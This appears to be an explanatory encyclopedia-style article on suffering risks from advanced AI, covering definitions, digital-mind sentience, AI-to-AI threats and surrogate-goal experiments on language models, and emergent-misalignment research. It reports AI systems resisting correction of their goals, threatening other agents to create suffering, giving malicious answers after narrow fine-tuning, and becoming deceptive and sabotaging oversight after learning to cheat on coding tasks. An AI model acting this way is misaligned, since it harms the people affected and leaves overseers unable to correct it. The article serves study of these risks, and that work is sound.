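# Suffering risks from advanced AI, and Roko's basilisk

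## Existential risk, suffering risk and the basilisk defined

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Writers on the subject most often propose advanced artificial intelligence as the cause. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. In it, a future AI punishes people who foresaw that it might exist and did not help to bring it about. The term "suffering risk" covers a class of possible outcomes, whatever their cause, while the basilisk is a single argument about what one hypothetical AI would have reason to do. People often confuse the two because both are associated with very powerful AI and terrible suffering.

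### Basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. It could invent new technologies and outplan its opponents, so the future might come to depend on its goals. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those that its makers, or humanity at large, would want it to have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early example in *Existential Risks*. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the makers left most of what they cared about out of the goal and the AI is powerful enough for that omission to be fatal, not because the AI hates anyone.

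A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload, which Bostrom described as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the brain's computations, or it might be an AI with no human original. Philosophers dispute whether either could suffer. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives one argument that they could, in which a living brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. Anyone who thinks the finished machine feels nothing has to explain when the feeling stopped. This argument supports the sentience (the capacity to feel) of uploads better than that of AI in general, because an AI's inner workings need not resemble a brain's. Baumann concludes only that artificial sentience is plausible in principle and that moral concern does not require certainty.

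Many of the scenarios involve digital minds because they could exist in very large numbers, but a suffering risk does not require them. Baumann gives the example of spreading wild animals to other planets, along with the hunger and disease they suffer in nature. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, adds that industrialised animal exploitation and authoritarian social control would be just as dangerous if digital minds turned out to be impossible.

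The last term, expected value, is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of harm to a million beings has an expected toll of 10,000, ten times that of a harm to 1,000 that is sure to happen. Baumann (2017), in his introduction to suffering risks, measures the seriousness of a risk this way, multiplying its scope by its probability. "Expected future suffering" is the sum of the suffering in every possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. It can be very large even if the most likely future contains little suffering, because a few improbable and terrible futures can make up most of the total.

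### Bostrom's definition and his grid

The idea of a suffering risk developed alongside that of an existential risk, or x-risk. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the harm "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half of the definition covers extinction, and the second covers futures in which intelligent life survives but achieves little of its potential, for instance under a world government that permanently ends all progress.

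He placed such risks on a grid. One axis was scope, meaning whether a risk affects one person, a local group or all of humankind. The other was intensity, meaning whether the harm to each person is "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples them. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

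In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) renamed the second axis severity and divided both scales into more levels. Scope now ran up to "pan-generational", for risks that affect all or almost all future generations, and severity up to "crushing", for death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A risk was existential if it reached at least these two levels.

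Both versions put a future with nobody in it in the same cell as a future full of people in misery. Bostrom's "terminal" category included death, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement, and his "crushing" category included both death and a ruined life. In a note to the 2013 article, he wrote that the axes could be extended to a "cosmic" scope, for disasters that would destroy the potential for intelligent life across the reachable universe, and a "hellish" severity, for states much worse than death. He said that he would not explore either.

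Max Daniel explored that part of the grid in the talk on which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) is based. The center, a research group that works mainly on suffering risks, was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Daniel argued that being tortured for the rest of one's life, with no chance of escape, is arguably worse than a fatal crash, so the severity scale cannot end at death. His real-life example was factory farming. He assumed general agreement that the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. He described suffering risks as about as severe as factory farming but far wider in scope. Using Bostrom's labels for the extreme levels, the four cases are as follows.

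| Case | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | Personal | Crushing: death |
| Factory farming | Global at most: very many animals, on one planet | Hellish: lives arguably worse than none |
| Human extinction | Pan-generational: all future generations | Crushing: the loss of everything valuable |
| Suffering risk | Cosmic: sentient beings far beyond Earth | Hellish: severe suffering |

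The second row requires a change to how Bostrom measured scope. He counted human beings, and by that measure factory farming is hardly a harm. It belongs on the grid only if animals count too, as they do for Daniel and Baumann. The table also omits probability, which Bostrom treated as a third dimension. Suffering risks are in the last row because of how Daniel defined them, so their position doesn't indicate how likely they are.

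### Two definitions of a suffering risk

The term goes back to Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes on how to reduce suffering. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) focuses chiefly on space colonisation. He estimated a chance of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced, counting only suffering, not happiness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor used the short names "suffering risks" and "s-risks" in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term.

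Two definitions of suffering risk are in use. Daniel's 2017 definition sets an absolute threshold. It counts a risk as a suffering risk if an adverse outcome would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", meaning suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

Althaus and Gloor, in their text as last revised in 2019, define suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant", they mean "significant relative to expected future suffering". They further narrow the comparison to "expected action-relevant suffering in the future", that is, suffering that people now could do something about.

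The two tests can disagree about the same event. Let all the suffering on Earth so far count as one unit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a future with a million units of suffering that present action could affect, and expects about one unit otherwise. Expected future suffering is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or roughly 10,000 units. An event that would add 100 units plausibly meets Daniel's test, because that is a hundred times all the suffering on Earth so far. But it is only 1% of expected future suffering, and it is at least doubtful whether that is significant.

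The relative definition can also include events that a comparison with past suffering would exclude. A second forecaster is sure that humanity will never leave Earth and expects only half a unit of suffering from now on. An event that causes a fifth of a unit falls far short of exceeding all past suffering, but it equals 40% of what this forecaster expects, so it seems to qualify under the relative definition. A catastrophe confined to one planet could then be a suffering risk, which doesn't fit well with the word "cosmically".

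The relative threshold connects the definition to decisions. For someone choosing what to work on, the history of suffering on Earth is a rather arbitrary yardstick, and knowing which events account for a large part of the future suffering that someone could still prevent is more useful. However, nobody can apply the threshold without a forecast of that suffering, so two people could agree on everything an event would do and still disagree on whether it is a suffering risk.

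The definition compares an s-risk only with suffering that people can influence, because distant galaxies might already contain enormous amounts of suffering that no one on Earth can ever affect. If that suffering were included in the comparison, nothing people could cause or prevent would be significant beside it. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) instead calls such suffering a "non-influenceable" s-risk that is not worth anybody's effort.

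Neither definition is precise, because "vastly" and "significant" aren't quantified. Baumann comes closest to giving a number when he requires an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but current suffering is a third benchmark. His FAQ gives both the absolute and the relative definition. The LessWrong wiki entry gives the absolute one, and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the relative one. The choice will rarely matter for scenarios that fill whole galaxies with suffering.

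### Three test cases

Daniel began his talk with a story from the series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade uploaded human minds to run their owners' smart homes, and an upload named Greta refuses. He speeds up time for her, so she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If uploads can feel, this is severe suffering, but it is not an s-risk on either definition because it happens to one mind. To make it one, Daniel asked his audience to multiply Greta's confinement by many orders of magnitude, as might happen in a very large population of uploads.

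Factory farming also falls short on scope, though less obviously. It doesn't meet Daniel's definition because what farmed animals have suffered up to now is part of all the suffering on Earth so far, and so cannot exceed it. Baumann also excludes factory farming because its scope is not astronomical, but treats it as a precedent that resembles an s-risk in structure on a smaller scale. The answer is less clear under the relative definition, because farming could make up a large share of the suffering that people can still prevent if it went on for centuries and humanity stayed on one planet.

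The third case comes from Althaus and Gloor. A future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event then creates 10^25 unhappy ones. They call the event an s-risk but not an x-risk. The number of victims is beyond imagination, more than a quadrillion times the number of people now alive. As a proportion it is tiny:

10^25 ÷ 10^35 = 10^−10

That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Intelligent life has survived and flourished almost everywhere, so nothing seems to have drastically curtailed its potential. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that the event is an x-risk in a rather weak sense, since the future would have been even better if those 10^25 beings had been happy too.

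### Whether every suffering risk is an existential risk

The verdict on that last case depends on an assumption about value. Say that one unhappy life cancels the worth of *w* happy ones, and that worth simply adds up. The number *w* is what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate: how much happiness a person's values require to outweigh a given amount of suffering. The net value of the future, counted in happy lives, is then

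10^35 − *w* × 10^25

If *w* is 1, the event reduces the total by one ten-billionth, which nobody would call drastic. If *w* is a billion, it reduces the total by a tenth. At ten billion the suffering cancels all the happiness, and above that the future is worse than an empty universe. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering will judge the future worse than an empty universe however many happy beings it contains. For people with values like these, the event ruins the potential of intelligent life and is therefore an existential catastrophe.

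The disagreement does not require an exchange rate as extreme as ten billion. Daniel presented suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks, but qualified this in a passage revised in 2019 with the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. If the suffering and happiness are equally intense, they cancel out when a unit of suffering counts three times as much as a unit of happiness. Anyone who thinks such a universe fulfils humanity's potential must hold that its happiness outweighs its suffering. Daniel observed that moral views differ on how much it matters to prevent that suffering.

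Baumann describes two positions on how existential risks (x-risks) and suffering risks (s-risks) relate. In the first, the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. An uncontrolled AI could be both an x-risk and an s-risk. An empty universe is only an x-risk. A thriving civilisation that relies on "suffering subroutines", computations complex enough to feel pain, is only an s-risk, and a utopia is neither. The second position interprets "potential" in the definition of x-risk as the potential for a future that is good by one's own values. If a future is good only when it is free of severe suffering, then every s-risk is an x-risk by definition. The LessWrong entry also counts s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's wording.

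Bostrom's 2013 account leaves room for this dispute because it treats existential risk as a partly evaluative notion. He counts extinction whatever one's values are, even if it would not be bad on balance. But it takes a value judgement to identify a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved. Most suffering risks also require such a judgement, since they usually involve a civilisation or an AI that survives and becomes powerful. The disagreement about subclasses is therefore mostly about how to weigh suffering against other values, and a better definition would not resolve it.

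*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* notes that people discussing AI often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, and in that narrower sense suffering risks are clearly a separate category. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, also distinguishes astronomical suffering, extinction and the failure to create positive value. He considers them together partly because a measure against one may make another more likely.

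### Incidental, agential and natural suffering risks

The definitions so far concern only the amount of suffering. Baumann also sorts suffering risks by how the suffering comes about, and later writers have largely adopted his three types:

- **Natural:** suffering that arises without the involvement of any powerful agent, as it would if animals lived and died painfully on many planets.
- **Incidental:** suffering that is a by-product of the pursuit of some other goal, by agents who are indifferent to it or unwilling to pay the cost of avoiding it.
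- **Agential:** suffering that an agent inflicts on purpose, whether from sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat.

Baumann finds the natural type the least worrying because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. If humans made other planets habitable and brought wild animals there, the animals' suffering would look natural, but he classes it as incidental because human choices would have caused it. He also assigns indifference to the incidental type, while 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, lists indifference to other groups alongside hatred as a source of agential risks. Baumann's version is easier to apply because it reserves the agential type for cases in which someone means to cause harm. The punishment in Roko's thought experiment would be agential by this definition, but the classification doesn't imply that it would be large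 enough to count as a suffering risk.

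## How advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale

Researchers have proposed several ways in which advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI pursuing some unrelated goal might create minds that are useful to it but suffer, or people might create such minds without noticing the suffering. Powerful agents in a conflict might threaten to cause suffering and then carry out the threat. Cruel people or vindictive AIs might gain control of the future. An AI with almost the right goals might do more harm than one with entirely alien goals. Settlers in space might also spread wild-animal suffering to other planets.

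The scale comes from space and computing power. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million suffered severely, there would be 10^19 victims, more than a billion times the number of people now alive. Suffering could therefore be astronomical even if it affected only a small fraction of future minds. The harder part is usually explaining why whoever controls such resources would cause the suffering or let it happen.

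### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of the victims in these scenarios are digital minds. If digital minds cannot suffer, an AI would not harm trillions of worker programs by running them, and people would not harm machines by neglecting them.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main positions on whether AI could be conscious. Substrate neutrality is the view that consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material, so it might arise in silicon as well as in nerve cells. Biological essentialism is the view that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs metabolism or some structure found only in organisms. Strong forms of biological essentialism rule out conscious AI. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards substrate neutrality, as did Max Daniel in his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term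 Risk. He claimed that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle.

Even if they are right, a conscious machine might not suffer. Consciousness is the capacity for any subjective experience, such as seeing red, while sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A suffering risk requires sentience, and philosophers disagree about whether a being could be conscious without being sentient. The number of sufferers would also depend on how complex a program must be to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can suffer, a careless AI would create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. There would be fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed.

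Fernandez and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing AI systems were probably not conscious, but added that nobody had a reliable way to tell. The scenarios involve very different systems. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer lowers the expected toll of the purely digital scenarios, but a 20% chance that they can would only reduce figures like 10^19 to a fifth of their size.

### Useful minds and "mind crime"

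In the simplest scenario, nobody intends to cause suffering. People build a superintelligence whose goal has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, and it gains enough power to pursue that goal without opposition. The usual example is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. It needs labour, so it creates subordinate programs to run its factories and build its spacecraft. If programs that feel pain do this work better, or are easier to build, the AI builds them, because its goal gives it no reason to avoid causing pain.

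Sotala and Gloor support the step about pain with an argument from evolution. Pain guides the behaviour of many kinds of animals, and the fact that it evolved suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. They also explain why the workers might feel pain but little joy. In 1998, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson published the hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, as fear prompts flight, while positive emotions prompt open-ended activity such as play, through which individuals build up skills and friendships. An AI that controlled its workers centrally would have a use for the specific reactions, but it might have little use for workers who build up such resources of their own.

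The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can start from scratch, whereas evolution could only make small changes to existing creatures. Plenty of software already corrects its own errors without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between good and better states without ever suffering. DiGiovanni concedes that if painless workers are very easy to design, a suffering risk of this kind is unlikely by default. If designing them takes extra effort, some agents won't have enough reason to bother. An entirely indifferent AI would not make even a trivial effort, so whether its workers suffer would depend on whether painless ones are any harder to design, which nobody knows yet.

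"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for harm that an AI could do to minds inside its own computations. In the example that Sotala and Gloor take from him, an AI simulates human beings in such detail that the simulations are conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then deletes them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet alien civilisations that could interfere with its plans. Each run could contain countless generations of animals that starve or are killed by predators. As DiGiovanni notes, helping them would make the simulation less accurate and would also take time and effort.

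In this version, the simulated animals suffer because the animals they copy would have suffered, so the argument does not depend on pain being an efficient way to control workers. It does require a reason to simulate creatures in such detail. Meteorologists predict rain without tracking every molecule of air, and a superintelligence might likewise learn all it needs about aliens from a coarse model with no minds in it. DiGiovanni answers that finer simulations would give better forecasts, which almost any civilisation with complex plans would want. That seems true, but the extra accuracy would still have to be worth the extra computing power.

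An AI could also cause such suffering with goals that sound benevolent. Sotala and Gloor describe one that cares only about humans, or minds sufficiently like theirs, and so disregards the welfare of its own subprograms. Another of their examples follows classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness minus suffering. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. By that estimate, an hour's delay would lose 3.6 × 10^17 lives, so an AI that took it literally might immediately launch probes run by suffering programs rather than spend an hour designing ones that don't suffer.

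The scenario doesn't require a single dominant AI either. Bostrom considers an economy in which most minds are uploads that work constantly, and notes that happy minds might not be the most productive. If anxious ones worked harder, any firm that insisted on happy workers would lose business to its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads in such an economy to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

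Sotala and Gloor also consider evidence that people cope with hardship better than outsiders expect. In a study of slums in Calcutta, residents reported being satisfied with many parts of their lives. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. This is some reason for optimism about copies of human minds. But Sotala and Gloor caution that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, which people can have alongside many painful feelings.

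### Minds that cannot complain

People could also cause the suffering themselves. Daniel suggested that the first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language. A company might build them without realising they are sentient, and make many copies because they are useful. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the people responsible might well stop if they knew.

Fernandez and colleagues place this case among four possible futures, defined by whether AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be the one in which AIs are conscious and society denies it. The second worst is the opposite mistake, in which people give moral weight to machines that feel nothing, possibly at the expense of humans and animals. They argue that the first mistake could last because it is very hard to forecast whether conscious AI will arrive and very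 hard to reverse course once it has. The interests of future AIs also carry little weight in politics, since these AIs do not exist yet and perhaps never could.

An AI's ability to speak would not necessarily help people tell whether it is suffering. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model's claim to be in pain is poor evidence that it is. A denial is equally poor evidence, because developers can train a model to say it feels nothing.

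The treatment of farmed animals suggests that learning that digital workers suffer would not be enough to make people change their ways. A committee of the U.S. National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of pain, yet farmers and fishers have not stopped using them. Sotala and Gloor cite a United Nations estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. DiGiovanni compares the use of digital workers to slavery, in which most of the suffering came from the owners' pursuit of profit and people allowed it because they gave the victims little moral weight. However, DiGiovanni also mentions that people have come to include more and more beings in their moral concern, which might lead them to treat digital workers better.

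The comparison with farming may be too pessimistic in one respect. A programmer might be able to edit a digital worker so that it does its job without suffering, whereas a farmer cannot remove a hen's capacity for pain. Decent treatment could then require so little sacrifice that ordinary concern would be enough. But the neglect scenario is much more dangerous if society hands control to AI systems with fixed values early on, because a later change of heart might have no effect.

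### Conflict between powerful agents

Two AIs with different goals might compete for the same resources. If one is trying to prevent suffering, the other could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless it gets a larger share. The threatening AI need not want anyone to suffer. Similarly, in Daniel's example, Matt tormented the upload Greta only to make her work. There may be no suffering if the target gives in, but the catastrophe happens if it refuses and the other AI carries out the threat.

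Both sides would then be worse off than if they had reached a deal. DiGiovanni argues that even very intelligent agents could let this happen, because the known causes of war between rational human opponents would apply to AIs as well. Each side may have private information and misjudge how far the other will go. The two may insist on different but equally reasonable ideas of a fair division. A threatener may also have bound itself in advance to carry out its threats, because nobody would take them seriously otherwise, and so be unable to reconsider when the target refuses.

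AIs may be able to avoid conflict in ways that human leaders cannot. Two AIs might show each other their code, so that each could verify what the other would do and make its cooperation conditional on that. DiGiovanni lists research on such methods among the more promising ways to reduce suffering risks. But laboratories that train their AIs separately might give them incompatible standards for bargaining, and no one has yet shown how powerful AIs would negotiate.

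The scenario complicates a safety measure that Sotala and Gloor discuss, which is to give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails. Reducing suffering looks like an obvious choice, but in a world with several superintelligences, every rival would know that it could pressure the AI by threatening to cause suffering.

### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Baumann proposed a remedy called a surrogate goal. A person gives their AI agent the additional goal of preventing some harmless event, which the agent treats as just as bad as the real harm. Opponents then have reason to threaten the harmless event instead.

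*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care just as much if Alice burns $100 of her own money, so she could threaten that instead.

To see who gains, suppose leaving the market costs Bob $300 and earns Alice $300, while the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business. Suppose also that his agent gives in to 60% of threats of either kind, and that Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

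| Outcome | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | Bob loses $300, Alice gains $300 | Bob loses $300, Alice gains $300 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | Bob loses $500, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
| Average | Bob loses $380, Alice gains $140 | Bob loses $180, Alice gains $140 |

Alice does equally well with or without the arrangement, so she has no reason to resist it, and Bob's average loss falls by more than half. In a conflict between AIs, the advertisements might correspond to creating a million suffering minds, and the burnt money to spending the same amount of computing power on meaningless calculations. If bargaining failed, the threatener would waste its computing power and nobody would suffer.

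The arrangement does not stop the threats or protect Bob's place in the market. It also leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat. If it gave in to only 55% of threats about advertisements, Alice's average gain from them would fall to $120, and she would prefer to threaten to burn money. Above all, she has to believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money, because threatening something the target only pretends to value gets her nothing.

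Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario came with three threats: an ordinary one, such as spreading damaging rumours; a threat to burn the same amount of money; and a pointless one. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

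Simply telling the model to adopt a surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples) gave the closest match. Nearly as good was a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites that threat as the ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version with no mention of surrogate goals in its input.

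The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, to check that the models had not become too sensitive to burning money in general. The three-step procedure shifted the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for simple prompting without step-by-step reasoning. On balance, the researchers favoured the three-step procedure.

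This experiment is still far removed from a suffering risk. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, read short written threats and chose whether to give in or refuse. No opposing AI was trying to exploit them, and nothing was at stake. Some models initially seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could measure anything. The experiment shows that a language model can treat two threats alike, but it did not test whether an opponent would believe this, and it provides no evidence about how often AIs would threaten one another.

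### Malicious people and malicious AIs

Daniel thought deliberate cruelty accounted for only a tiny part of the danger, because very few people want suffering for its own sake. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann took the possibility more seriously in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). DiGiovanni, who draws on their work, describes four traits known as the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Psychologists have found that these traits tend to occur together, so a person who enjoys cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. If someone like that used advanced AI to establish a stable regime, the cruelty could continue indefinitely.

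The correlation is suggestive, but it is little evidence about who would end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone cruel to rivals may have no wish to create suffering on other planets. Retribution is a more common motive. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when punishing them deters nobody, and a dictator could use extreme punishments to display power. Sotala and Gloor note that advanced technology might let a society keep criminals alive and torture them without end. They also point out that the Romans watched gladiators, some of them convicts, for entertainment. People in the future might likewise play games in simulated worlds full of sentient characters who exist only to be hurt.

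Rare motives matter more when power is widely shared without limits. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used this gift for cruelty, there would be 8,000 such people among eight billion owners. A single restriction on all owners would prevent this, so the scenario depends on the makers mistakenly leaving it out.

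An AI might also develop malicious motives of its own. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour spite, as evolution sometimes did, for instance if a reputation for revenge deters rivals. He adds that an AI that learns from human writing might imitate human vengefulness, and cites the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example. Researchers have since studied a related effect under controlled conditions.

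### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area leads to harmful behaviour in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the different sets of answers.

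The researchers asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make quick money, a copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

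Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same effect in four openly available models from three families. They trained the models on bad medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight open-ended questions and sampled 30 answers to each. Between 16.67% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. When models were trained on good advice in the same subjects, at most 0.42% of answers were misaligned, or one in 240.

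Both teams looked for the cause inside the models, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Wang and colleagues identified a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it improved misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues raised one model's rate of misaligned answers to 62% by strengthening a single feature, well above any rate their fine-tuning had achieved. Both teams favour the explanation that a model learns about villainous characters from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad answers makes it more likely to act like one.

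These results weaken one reason for dismissing malicious AI, which is that nobody would build it on purpose. Developers might produce something like malice by accident, even from training data with no mention of cruelty or power.

But these experiments do not come close to demonstrating a suffering risk. The models were answering questions chosen to elicit misaligned answers, and in Vetter's experiments most answers were still not misaligned. Recommending a bank robbery does not show that a model has the goal of making anyone suffer. None of the models controlled resources or showed that it would pursue a harmful goal over a long period. The effect was also easy to reverse. In one of the OpenAI experiments, further training on 200 harmless examples removed it completely. Not every kind of bad training has this effect, either. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on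 real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, although model-generated question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did.

An AI with malicious motives would have to keep them through further training, either hide them or overcome opposition, and gain enormous power before it could act on them to cause astronomical suffering. The experiments concern only how the motives might first arise.

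### Near misses

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI with such a goal might cause suffering as a side effect, but it would have no reason to seek it out. But if an AI has learned about human values, suffering is one of the things that affect its decisions. DiGiovanni and others therefore worry about a near miss, in which developers get an AI's goals almost right and the remaining error makes the outcome worse than complete failure would.

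The starkest example is a reversed sign. Suppose an AI chooses its actions to maximise *V*, its internal measure of how good the world is by human standards. If a bug makes it maximise −*V* instead, it will try to make the world as bad as possible. DiGiovanni recounts a similar error on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly and a mistake made it produce as much of that text as possible.

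Other near misses involve a mistaken idea of what is good. An AI might aim to create many happy minds but misunderstand happiness, and so fill the universe with minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor worry about AIs that learn their values from human history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave such attitudes too much weight could allow a great deal of suffering for the sake of values that most people now find absurd.

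Developers would probably notice a sign error quickly in a weak AI, since it would behave terribly from the start. A powerful AI would have reason to prevent any correction, because changing its goals would make its current ones less likely to be achieved. A sign error is therefore most dangerous if it appears late, after the AI is strong enough to resist. A subtler error in how happiness is defined might escape notice for much longer, since the AI could appear well-intentioned in every test.

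Near misses complicate the case for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sotala and Gloor recommend such research because most people do not want astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni agrees that it can help but doubts that it reliably reduces suffering risks, partly because progress that falls just short could make a near miss more likely. Teaching an AI to care about more kinds of beings carries a similar risk. Success would protect more beings, but an error could turn the AI against all of them.

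Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, has proposed keeping an AI's design far from any design that would cause such suffering. One way would be never to give the AI a full description of human values. Without one, the AI could not work out which worlds people would consider worse than death, even if its goal were reversed. Extortionists would also have less to threaten people with. But this may be hard to do with language models, because the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that these models learn detailed ideas of cruelty and villainy from ordinary text before anyone tries to teach them values.

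### Wild animals on other planets

Baumann's example of wild animals on other planets does not depend on digital minds. Settlers might bring animals to planets they had made habitable, or send microbes from which animals could evolve. DiGiovanni reasons that, without intervention, each planet would on average produce as much suffering as Earth's evolutionary history. A thousand such planets would then produce about a thousand times as much, which would plausibly meet the definition of a suffering risk, though this might take hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

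It is unclear whether anyone would want to do this. Digital minds would probably use energy far more efficiently than animals, so a civilisation interested in growth or happiness would have little reason to create jungles. DiGiovanni replies that many people value untouched nature for its own sake and would not accept a digital substitute. Some of them might think spreading life is worth the suffering it would bring.

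Future people might also be much better at helping wild animals. People today can reasonably worry that large interventions in nature would do more harm than good, but AI-assisted forecasting could reduce that risk. DiGiovanni thinks concern for wild animals might grow as helping them became easier. But people might instead continue to see the animals' suffering as nobody's responsibility, or object to interfering with nature even when they could do so safely.

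Advanced AI matters here mainly because it could make settling other planets practical. A misaligned AI would have no particular reason to spread wildlife, except perhaps in simulations. An AI that faithfully did what people asked might be more likely to spread it, if enough people asked for living planets without thinking about the animals.

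## The argument for giving suffering risks priority

Suffering on an astronomical scale would be a catastrophe, but this alone does not show that anyone should work on preventing it. Daniel illustrated this in his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk with an argument he considered flawed: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; suffering risks are the worst risks; therefore, the best thing to do is to prevent suffering risks.

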